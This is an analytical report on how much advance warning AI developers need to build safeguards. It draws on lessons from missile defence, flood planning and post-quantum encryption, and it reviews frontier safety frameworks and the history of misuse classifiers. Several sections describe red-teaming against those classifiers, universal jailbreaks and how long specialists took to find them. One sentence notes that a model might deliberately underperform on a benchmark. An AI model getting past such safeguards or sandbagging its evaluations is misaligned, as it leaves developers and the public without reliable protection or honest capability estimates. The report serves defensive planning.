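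The 1995 forecast was correct. Its 15 years ended in 2010, and North Korea first tested a missile that could reach any US state (probably only Alaska) in 2017. But the Rumsfeld Commission answered a question that mattered more for "3+3", which was how much notice the United States would get. If planners need three years to respond and might get only two years' notice, an estimate that the threat is probably 15 years away does not help them. The response gave the department a defence 13 years before the threat it was meant for, but a weak one. The department installed interceptors before it had finished testing them and later had to repair and replace parts. The system has hit its target in only a little over half of its tests.

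Developers who build most of a safeguard in advance, and finish it when a test detects a dangerous capability, are following a version of "3+3". They need to detect the capability early enough to complete the last stage. If that stage takes three months and a company tests only its finished models, it may find the capability too late to have the safeguard ready for release. It can get more warning by testing a model repeatedly during training, and it can postpone the release. The United States could do neither with North Korean missiles. A government that fears a foreign laboratory's next model is in much the same position as the Rumsfeld Commission, and should assume that it will get little warning.

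### Reviewing a weapon when the threat changes

American weapons programmes now link forecasts to designs more formally. For each major programme, intelligence analysts write a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report, which describes what an adversary is likely to have during the years the weapon will be in use. For the largest programmes, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which does not run them, checks and approves the report.

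The programme's managers and the analysts also agree on *critical intelligence parameters*, which are values of a foreign capability beyond which the weapon might no longer do its job. Suppose engineers design an aircraft to launch its missiles from 200 kilometres away, because enemy air defences reach 180. The parameter might then be an air-defence range of 200 kilometres. If analysts conclude that the enemy has passed it, they notify the managers, who must review whether to change the design, the tactics or the requirement.

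This fills the gap in the 1928 rule, because the people involved decide in advance which observation forces a review. The response can still be slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in June 2025 that major weapons programmes expected to take almost 12 years on average from their start to deliver an initial capability. A parameter that triggers a review in year 10 comes too late for anything except a modification, so the threat assessment has to extend much further into the future than the indicator.

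AI developers' capability thresholds resemble critical intelligence parameters, but the company that builds the model usually also decides which capabilities matter and whether a test has found them. If an outside body had to approve the threat assessment, as the Defense Intelligence Agency does, the company would find it harder to choose a threshold that suits it. The indicators for AI are also worse because they stop being useful sooner. METR's tasks became too easy for leading models within months of the enlarged set's release, whereas a missile's range in kilometres will mean the same thing in ten years.

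### Working backwards from the water level

Flood planners have a steadier indicator. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that protects most of London from high tides and storm surges, came into use in 1982. A flood had killed 14 people in London in 1928, but it took the North Sea flood of 1953 to persuade the government to act, and the barrier took another 29 years. With lead times this long, engineers must act well before the water nears the top of the walls, even though they cannot confidently predict how high the sea will be in 2100.

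The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, therefore begins with the defences instead of a forecast date. Its planners took a set of measures, including higher river walls, changes to the existing barrier and a new barrier, and worked out the rise in extreme water levels that each could withstand. They then estimated when the water might reach each limit under different climate scenarios, and subtracted the time needed to plan and build the next measure to get the date by which they would have to decide on it. Planners call this method *adaptive pathways*, because an early measure leaves several later ones open, and how soon they have to choose depends on how fast the water rises.

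As a hypothetical example of how the decision date moves, suppose the present defences can cope with another 50 centimetres of sea level rise, and a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build.

| Rate of sea level rise | Limit reached in | Decide in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm a year | 100 years | 70 years |
| 8 mm a year | About 63 years | About 33 years |
| 10 mm a year | 50 years | 20 years |

Doubling the rate halves the time to the limit but cuts the time left for the decision by more than two thirds, because construction still takes as long. The planners monitor ten indicators, such as the sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes, and use them to revise the dates. In the 2023 update they brought forward the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. They also called for a decision on the estuary's end-of-century defences by 2040,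 instead of about 2050, so that those defences could be in place by 2070.

AI planners can copy the order of the steps. Without agreeing on a median date, they can ask what level of capability each safeguard can cope with, how long it would take to replace, and what measurement should prompt the decision. The 2023 revision moved a deadline 42 years away 15 years closer and still left 27 years for the work, but Lifland's revision of his AI forecast in November 2026 left no later decision point for a planner who needed two years of lead time.

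Tide gauges also directly measure the sea level that causes flooding. A coding benchmark is a much less direct measure of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and a model might deliberately underperform on it. However, a developer can postpone its next model if the safeguard is late, whereas the Environment Agency cannot slow the sea's rise.

### Encryption and the time already lost

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. Nobody has built one, but an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the resulting deadline to an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to move to encryption that resists quantum computers, and *z* the years until such a computer exists. An organisation has a problem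 if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

The organisation will keep sending messages under the old encryption until year *y*, and the last of them must stay secret until year *x* + *y*. Suppose migration takes 8 years and the computer arrives in 12.

| Kind of data | Secret for | *x* + *y* | Result if *z* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived login codes | Less than 1 year | Under 9 years | More than 3 years to spare |
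| Commercial contracts | 5 years | 13 years | Messages sent in the last year before migration ends are exposed |
| Medical records | 30 years | 38 years | Everything sent until migration ends, and for the past 18 years, is exposed |

The owner of the medical records is late even if migration takes no time, because 30 is greater than 12. Migrating quickly still protects new messages, but nothing can protect those an attacker has already copied. Because *z* is uncertain, an organisation with valuable secrets should use an early percentile of its forecast.

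Governments have turned this reasoning into deadlines. In March 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to work out by 2028 what they need to change, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. Under the European Union's roadmap of June 2025, member states should begin by the end of 2026, protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030, and move as many other systems as feasible by 2035. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed in a November 2024 draft to discourage the most common older methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035.

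These dates imply a forecast, even if nobody intended one. If an organisation finishes in 2035 and its last unprotected messages must stay secret for ten years, it is safe only if no attacker has a suitable quantum computer before 2045. That is a risky assumption for an organisation with long-lived secrets, because estimates of how large the computer must be have fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a widely used form of encryption would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to fewer than one million. Better algorithms lowered the threshold without anyone building a larger machine, just as better tools can enable an existing AI model to perform a dangerous task.

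Mosca's *x* matters for AI wherever a theft or disclosure cannot be undone. Someone who steals a model's weights can keep them until better tools or further training make them dangerous. Laboratory data published today will still be available when a later model can explain how to misuse it. In these cases, a planner who counts back only from the date the threshold is crossed starts too late, because the exposure begins years earlier.

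Encryption planners have one advantage over AI developers because they know what they are migrating to. NIST published its first finished standards for quantum-resistant encryption in August 2024, and organisations can expect them to last for some time. An AI developer that finishes a safeguard for one model may have to rebuild part of it for the next, which would restart the *y* in its calculation.

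## How do AI developers' safety frameworks build in advance warning?

Developers get warning of a dangerous capability mainly from the safety buffers in their tests. Anthropic also publishes a work plan with target dates. Both depend on forecasts. For example, a developer has to guess how fast models will improve between tests to choose the size of a buffer.

### A buffer measured in computing power

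Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels. The company placed its own models at level 2 and reserved level 3 for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. If a model triggered the level 3 tests before the level 3 protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

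The danger was that a model might cross the threshold after one test and before the next. Anthropic measured the gap between tests in *effective compute*, roughly the computing power it would have taken to train an equally capable model without any improvement in methods. If a new method gets the same result with a quarter of the computing power, a company that adopts it without changing its computing power increases its effective compute fourfold.

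Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and better tools. It aimed to set the warning threshold at a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model. This sixfold buffer is larger than the fourfold gap between tests, so a model just below the warning threshold at one test should still be below the dangerous level at the next, with some room to continue training while staff finished the evaluation.

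Anthropic also promised to forecast a new model's capabilities before each training run, including the model's chance of reaching the next level. And it promised to define level 4, with tests for it, before training its first level 3 model.

### How one interval can use up the buffer

The warning time a sixfold buffer gives depends on the pace of progress. A later version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), estimates that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. That growth combines a factor of 4.2 from more computing power, 2.8 from better algorithms, and 3 from improvements made after the main training run, though the last figure is an informal estimate. At that pace, effective compute grows 2.4-fold in three months and 5.9-fold in six, so the buffer would last about six months.

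Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the alarm is set at 100. A model tested today at 99 units doesn't trigger the alarm, and development continues at the same pace.

| Next test | Level at that test | Time left before 600 | Time left if the test takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 3 months | 241 | About 3 months | About 2 months |
| In 6 months | 586 | Less than 3 days | None |

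Testing every six months uses up almost the whole buffer before anyone learns that a model has reached the alarm level. Even testing every three months leaves only two months to build a safeguard that may take a year, so a buffer of this size gives a company time to stop training but not to finish the safeguard. To guarantee a year's warning at this pace, with tests every three months that each take a month, the alarm level would have to be less than a hundredth of the dangerous level. Many models that nobody considers risky would then set off the alarm.

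If AI research sped up so that effective compute grew 35-fold every six months, it would grow almost sixfold in three months, so even testing every three months would leave little of a sixfold buffer. Developers would need to test more often while their models were also becoming harder to evaluate.

### Replacing the number with a judgement

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. In a review of the policy's first year, on the web page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It also had not designed its tests in one risk area to establish a sixfold buffer, and it could not confidently predict the size of a buffer with its methods. Anthropic lengthened the testing interval to six months because the three-month deadline had pushed teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

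Under version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic would test a model fully after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In the example above, the fourfold rule would not have triggered the test sooner than the six-month rule. Anthropic tracked improvements made after the main training run by elapsed time, not effective compute, and the other two sources of growth together raise effective compute only about 3.4 times in six months.

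Staff also had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances, and to forecast informally how much its results would improve before the next full test. If they could not make that argument, Anthropic would treat the model as though it had reached the threshold. This is a better rule for ambiguous results, since the company has to strengthen its safeguards when it is unsure. But outsiders can no longer check the size of the buffer, because it now depends on the company's judgement of what counts as "sufficiently" far from the threshold.

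In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the next level in advance, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. It promised instead to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Engineers might therefore learn what safeguards level 4 requires only just before they need them, rather than before the company trains a level 3 model, as the 2023 promise required.

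### The 2 to 8 hour checkpoint

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also added an earlier checkpoint for automated research. A model reaches it when it can complete, without help, a wide range of software tasks that would take a human expert 2 to 8 hours. By then, Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, its level 3 security standard, which is meant to protect against theft by criminals and most other attackers but not by states that target the company specifically. Anthropic would also begin testing for the full research thresholds at that point.

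A checkpoint like this is useful because performance on software tasks is easier to measure than the ability to replace a researcher. But its range of 2 to 8 hours is wide. The time horizon must double twice to go from 2 hours to 8, which takes about six months at METR's fastest estimated rate and nearly nine at its middle one. A security team that aimed for the upper end could therefore finish more than half a year after one that aimed for the lower end.

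The checkpoint also gives no further warning once models pass it. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached the next threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

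Google DeepMind has a similar system but has not published a number. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Staff use *early-warning evaluations*, tests based on specific threats, to judge how close a model is to each level. They set an *alert threshold* slightly below each level to show when a model might reach that level before the next full assessment.

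When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. This usually means applying safeguards, but if staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold instead. They may also test more often if progress is shrinking the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level. Moving the threshold makes sense when it has triggered an alert too early, but the option also allows a company under commercial pressure to move a threshold because it is inconvenient.

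Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to its model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, on the previous model, explains that this part of the assessment covers how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and the newer model was stronger at cyber tasks, according to the quoted model card. The first alert is a planner's signal to begin work, but the second adds little, because an alert that is either on or off cannot show how much of the buffer below the critical level remains.

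Google DeepMind may also wait until a model reaches a critical level before choosing safeguards, since it cannot always predict which ones will suit future models. Any safeguard it has not started work on by then will be late by the full time it takes to prepare. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the "tracked" levels that the company has added below some of the critical ones to catch smaller harms, but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

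### A plan with dates

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), first published in February, sets goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. For many of the goals, Anthropic stated how confident it was of meeting them. For example, *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of finished or changed goals, shows that the company was "highly confident" of completing a report on data retention but only moderately confident of meeting a goal that needed new research.

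Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, calls the goals "not hard commitments". Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to weaken a goal merely because the company cannot meet it. It set the dates for the goals with its expectation in mind that automated research is plausible from early 2027.

### What counts as automated research?

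Version 3.4 also defines the threshold that this expectation refers to. For now Anthropic tests only for automation of AI research, and a model can meet the threshold in either of two ways. It could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires both of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects at least twice the previous rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The comparison is with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
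- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

If effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold, as much as in two normal years. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because research also depends on other inputs, such as computing power.

The July revision clarified that Anthropic would not consider the threshold met if AI tools doubled the rate of progress but a shortage of chips halved it again. Although the company would then depend on AI for half of its progress, the overall rate would be unchanged, and there may be no reason to expect it to rise.

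Anthropic has changed its definition of the threshold several times and concedes that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". The 2025 definition used average progress between 2018 and 2024 as its baseline, so a forecast made for that threshold may give the wrong date for the present one. The words "observes or expects" also mean that the company can declare the threshold crossed based on a forecast, as it did in November 2026, which gives earlier warning than waiting for the acceleration to appear in the data.

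### The record to October 2026

Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes to the roadmap. Together with the archive, it gives the following record.

| Goal | Target date | Position on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Met on March 29 |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Met by April 2 |
| Proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Declared met on July 8 |
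| Study of what extreme security would require | May 15, moved to September 30, 2026 | Broadly met, with little work on physical controls |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Met |
| Keep training and testing in line with Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave | October 1, 2026 | Retired on October 19, partly met |
| Automated search for ways around filters | January 1, 2027 | Met on October 6 |
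| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Central, searchable records of AI development | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Broad security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open, widened on October 19 |
| Proposal on independent evaluators inside AI companies | December 15, 2026 | Added on October 19 |
| Policy options for the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | Added on October 19 |

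Seven goals had left the list, and Anthropic counted six of them as met. This is a good record, but the company both set the goals and judged whether it had met them. Four of the six required only a report, a selection of projects, a set of proposals or a preliminary study, which a company can usually deliver if it assigns the staff. The automated search for ways around filters, finished nearly three months early, is stronger evidence because Anthropic had described it as a research problem and said in advance how it would judge success. The harder goals for monitoring and security were still open.

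### Do public dates force the work to happen?

Anthropic argues that public goals act as a "forcing function" for safety work, which often needs several departments to cooperate and can conflict with commercial priorities. A manager who wants engineers for a security project has a better case if the company has publicly said when it will be finished. Anthropic says its earlier policy had this effect on its level 3 protections.

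The log gives this argument some support. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed its study of extreme security by four and a half months so that the same people could work on broader security improvements. It had to explain the choice publicly, and without a published date outsiders would probably not have known about the delay. But nobody can observe how fast the work would have gone without the dates, and Anthropic declined to set a new dated goal for data retention that month, saying that internal processes already created enough pressure.

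The main objection is that a company can rewrite its own deadlines. On July 10, Anthropic changed its promise to update the public version of Claude's constitution within 90 days. The 90 days would start when it deployed a model trained on the new text, instead of when it changed the text internally. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it allows more time. On October 19, 18 days after the target date, it retired the whole goal. It had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended, and it had stopped routine checks of its training data because they found nothing that other reviews had missed. Stopping redundant checks is sensible, but only Anthropic was in a position to judge whether they were redundant.

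Within two years, Anthropic similarly dropped its three-month testing interval, its sixfold buffer and its promise to define the next level. Its February 2026 rewrite also dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic had a reason for each change, and some of the old rules were probably bad. But an outside planner who had relied on them would have had to start their plans again.

Anthropic must discuss any roadmap goals it has changed or missed in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers procedure rather than results, so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had kept a roadmap without judging whether its goals were enough. Even if Anthropic met every goal, it might fall short of its own recommendations for the industry, which would probably require security against the most capable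 states once research is automated.

Other leading developers give outsiders less to check. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member of the industry body has published a framework covering advanced cyber threats. Google DeepMind's framework has no target dates for future safeguards, though the company promises to review the document at least once a year. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no timetable for building safeguards either. A company may have a detailed internal schedule, but outsiders cannot tell whether its safeguards are on time until a model reaches the threshold.

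Safeguard deadlines can also fall too late if the forecast behind them is wrong. Anthropic's broad security improvements were due in July 2027, some months after the "early 2027" date it was preparing for. Anthropic announced on November 10, 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold. At that point, it had not logged the security improvements, the automated investigations or the central records as complete.

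## How long does it take to build safeguards against misuse?

Anthropic took 20 months to go from promising stronger protection against misuse to deploying it for customers. A developer who copied the method today could probably move faster, because Anthropic spent part of that time inventing it. How much faster depends on which parts of the work must be done in sequence.

### The order of the work

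The central safeguard is a *classifier*, a model that checks messages between users and an AI system and blocks anything it classifies as dangerous. Its builders worry most about *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would need many detailed answers over weeks or months, so a method that yielded only one answer would help them much less than a universal jailbreak.

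The builders first have to define the harm by listing permitted and forbidden content, because they can't finish any other step without these lists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers wrote theirs, which permit explaining high-school chemistry, for example, and forbid helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. Deciding what to forbid takes people who know how weapons are made, and Anthropic consulted outside biosecurity specialists.

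Engineers then turn the lists into training data. A language model without the usual refusals writes harmful and harmless questions and answers. Other software translates them, rewords them, and disguises them in ways attackers are known to use. Contractors supply ordinary questions so that the classifier also learns what to allow.

Once the classifier is trained, testers try to break it while engineers try to reduce its false refusals. A less sensitive classifier wrongly refuses fewer chemists but lets more attacks through, so the engineers have to test again after each adjustment. They also have to test the software around the classifier. In Anthropic's first large test, a software fault let up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) through after the classifier had triggered, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

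Vetted access and monitoring can go ahead in parallel. Some legitimate researchers need answers that the classifier blocks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how staff vet them by hand, checking whether their organisation is genuine, follows Anthropic's policies and keeps its information secure. For monitoring, Anthropic runs stronger but slower classifiers over past conversations, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. A developer can recruit people for this work before the classifier exists, but nobody can decide whom to exempt or what to investigate until the harm has been defined.

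None of these steps requires the dangerous model. Anthropic tested its new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not need them, and moved the testing to Claude Opus 4 when it came out. A developer can therefore do most of the work based on a forecast.

### Anthropic's classifiers from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its commitment in September 2023. It has not said when engineers began work on the classifiers, so 20 months is an upper limit on how long they took to build. The first public sign of testing came in August 2024, when *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards for universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's next generation of safeguards.

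Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated over two months. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype would have refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

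The researchers then lengthened the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. The improved version, which covered chemical weapons, blocked more than 95 percent of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

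In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past its classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, reports that 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Their task was easier than a real attacker's, because an automatic grader told them when they had succeeded and Anthropic did not repair the classifiers during the test.

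Later that month Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then decided to protect its next leading model in this way whether or not tests showed a need. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before they might be required, and expected to have to refine them (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). A last round of outside testing ended on May 18 (Anthropic, 2025), and Anthropic released Opus 4 four days later. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

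The version that needs less compute followed in January 2026, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It screens every conversation with a *probe*, a simple calculation on the numbers that the protected model produces internally as it writes. The probe uses almost no extra compute and passes about 5.5 percent of conversations to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together.

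| Version | Hours of testing by people | Refusals | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | About 4,700 | About 44% of traffic | High, no figure |
| Improved version, early 2025 | About 3,700, in the public test | 0.38 points more than without it | 23.7% |
| Deployed version, May 2025 | No figure | No figure | "Moderate" |
| Cheaper version, January 2026 | 1,736 | 0.05% of traffic | About 1% |

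In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final design refused about a third less traffic than an updated system of the old type, which refused 0.073 percent. The paper presents the final design's refusal rate as an 87 percent drop, but that comparison is with the original system and makes the improvement look larger. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The large gain was in efficiency, since the final design needs 3.5 percent of the computing that the old type used.

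The evidence that the new system is also harder to break is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the older type. At the older type's rate, they would have expected to find between three and four, and would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The result shows almost nothing about whether the new system is harder to break than the design just before it. Specialists working outside the reward programme had found universal jailbreaks for that earlier design, though only with much effort and automated tools.

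Engineers can use an external classifier with next year's model with little alteration, but a probe works on the internals of one particular model, so they have to train a new probe for each model. This probably adds little time, because they can reuse the data and the training takes little compute, but this small part of the work can't start until the model exists.

For a developer starting from nothing, the nine months between the August 2024 announcement and deployment are a better guide than the full 20, though some work must have come before the announcement. A company that already has a working research version might finish in three months, as Anthropic did after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both figures come from biology and chemistry, where experts can name the forbidden topics. Safeguards against cyberattacks would probably take longer to build, because security engineers and criminals often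 ask the same questions.

### OpenAI's preparation for biology

OpenAI's public record is shorter but similar. In February 2025, the company wrote in the safety report for its deep research tool that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, the level its framework calls High, and that it was investing more in safeguards. In April it released o3 with a monitor for biological risks. On June 18 it published *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, which said that OpenAI expected upcoming models to reach High and described its protections, including trained refusals, constant monitoring and adversarial testing. On July 17 it launched ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High in biology.

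The launch came 29 days after the June post, but OpenAI had been preparing for at least five months, so an outsider who took the post as the start of the work would badly underestimate the lead time. OpenAI's design resembles Anthropic's later one. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as a fast filter that detects when the topic is biology and runs a more compute-intensive check only when necessary. Since two companies arrived at much the same structure, there is some reason to think that a third could copy it without repeating all the research.

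### What has to happen before training

Classifiers, vetted access and monitoring sit outside the model, and a developer can add them after training. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests through further training after the main training run. But they have to finish removing dangerous material from its training text before the main run begins.

Suppose the main run takes four months, further training and testing take three, and engineers need three months to build a filter for the training text. The filter has to be ready before the main run starts, so they have to begin work on it ten months before release. If a classifier takes five months to build, they can start it five months before release, when the developer knows much more about what the model can do.

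Developers have to decide whether to filter training data before they can test the finished model. If a test then reveals a dangerous capability, a developer that wishes it had left out certain virology papers has to repeat the training run or try to make the model forget them, which researchers have found hard to do reliably. The decision to filter therefore rests on a forecast, supported at most by some evidence from earlier models.

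This gap may be tolerable for a model that stays on the developer's servers, since the classifier still screens its exchanges with users. An open-weight model has no such protection once people download it, but teaching it knowledge it never acquired takes more data and skill than training away its refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including some from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, some on unfiltered data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier safeguards for open weights, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used in training.

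These models are small by the standards of leading developers, and they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt. A model that can search the web might find information missing from its training data. Filtering also gets harder as models reason better, since they may work out some of the missing facts from permitted ones. Developers planning to release weights still have more reason to start early on filtering than on any other safeguard, and they can reuse the work for later models. For example, OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025 with tools it had built for GPT-4o.

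### How long a finished safeguard lasts

Classifiers need continuing repairs once they are in use. In May 2025, Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks within 1 to 10 days by adjusting the classifiers, but said a fix could take weeks to months if an attack exposed a basic flaw in the design. It predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days.

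Repairing a safeguard each time it is broken may be good enough against an attacker who needs help for months, because each repair interrupts the attacker's work. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against attackers who need only a little help. A planner who marks a safeguard "ready" on a schedule should therefore also set a maximum share of days on which it can be broken, and employ enough people to stay below that limit.

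The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2025, compares the safeguards on two models released six months apart. The institute's specialists needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one. Robustness varied greatly between companies and kinds of misuse, and the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

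Six months of work increased the effort needed to find a jailbreak fortyfold, which is fast progress for a security measure. But 7 hours is still only one working day for an expert, who can then share the jailbreak with people who could never have found it. These safeguards protect better against casual misuse than against a skilled and determined group. If attackers are forecast to become better equipped, work on stronger safeguards should start earlier.

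### Is AI shortening the work?

AI already does much of the routine work on classifiers. Models write most of the training data, and they can generate variations on a newly reported jailbreak so that engineers can retrain the classifier to block the whole family. In May 2025 Anthropic estimated that a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes to produce this way and one to two hours to evaluate. Deploying it could still take days. In an experiment on earlier test data, the method cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. It also raised the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent, which someone then has to fix.

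More recently, Anthropic has automated some of its safeguard testing. In February 2026, it set a roadmap goal of building, by January 2027, an automated search for ways around filters that could match everything outside participants in its reward programmes could find together. It met the goal on October 6, after seven and a half months. The company compared the system with the people who had attacked its biological-weapons classifiers for rewards between April and September, using eight questions on each of three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human programmes had taken weeks to months.

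As of October 19, Anthropic had promised a fuller account of its comparison but had not published it. The 24 comparisons also cover only eight questions, each used three times, so they are weaker evidence than 24 separate tasks would be. Part of the gap in speed is the difference between calendar time and working time. In the public test of early 2025, the successful participants needed an estimated 50 hours of effort on average, spread over several days. That test used older classifiers, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the machine's advantage may lie largely in running around the clock and starting without first having to recruit people.

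Developers could test each new version of a classifier within two days instead of waiting for a bounty programme to end. Suppose a safeguard takes five months to build: one to define the harm, one to make the data and train the classifier, two to test it and one to reduce false refusals. Cutting the tests to two days would shorten the total to just over three months. If AI also cut data and training to a week, the total would be about ten weeks, nearly all of it spent defining the harm and reducing false refusals.

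Those two steps are hard to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05 percent by running the new system on a month of real traffic, and faster computers would not shorten the time needed to collect that traffic. Experts still have to agree on what the classifier should block. Checking whether a laboratory is genuine requires corresponding with people, and Anthropic still combines automated detection with human review to enforce its rules.

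If AI progress also runs at 1.9 times its earlier rate, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a safeguard that once took five months to build would have to take about 2.6 months for the developer to be no worse off. In the example, faster testing alone doesn't save enough time, but faster testing and training together just do. Attackers can also automate their searches for jailbreaks. A developer can attack its own system without being banned, which is an advantage, but if a tool can find jailbreaks in two days, a well-funded attacker might find them as quickly.

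A developer should start the cheap early stages well ahead, including specifying what content is forbidden, building a vetting process and collecting harmless questions. Most of this work remains useful even if the forecast is wrong by a year.

### Lead times by measure

| Measure | Observed or estimated lead time | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, including the research | 9 to 20 months | Moderate: dated documents from one company, but no public start date |
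| Classifiers, with a research version in hand | About 3 months at Anthropic, at least 5 at OpenAI | Moderate: two cases, both with earlier work of unknown length |
| Cheaper redesign of working classifiers | Up to 8 months | Weak: one case, with no public start date |
| Testing by outside participants | 2 months for the prototype, weeks to months for later programmes | Good: several rounds with published dates or hours |
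| Automated testing | 24 to 48 hours a round, after 7.5 months of preparation | Weak to moderate: Anthropic's own result, without a full account |
| Measuring false refusals on real traffic | 1 month | Moderate: one measured case |
| Repairing a known jailbreak | 1 to 10 days, or weeks to months for a basic flaw | Moderate for simple repairs, weak for redesigns: company estimates |
| Vetted access and staff for monitoring | Unknown, probably months if the developer has to hire | Very weak: no measured case |
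| Removing dangerous training data | Complete before the main run, so often more than half a year before release | Strong on the order of the work, weak on its length |

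## How long does it take to protect models from theft?

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the classifiers, which run on the developer's servers. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND estimated that AI companies could take most of the urgent protective measures within about a year, but that the measures needed against the most capable states might take about five years.

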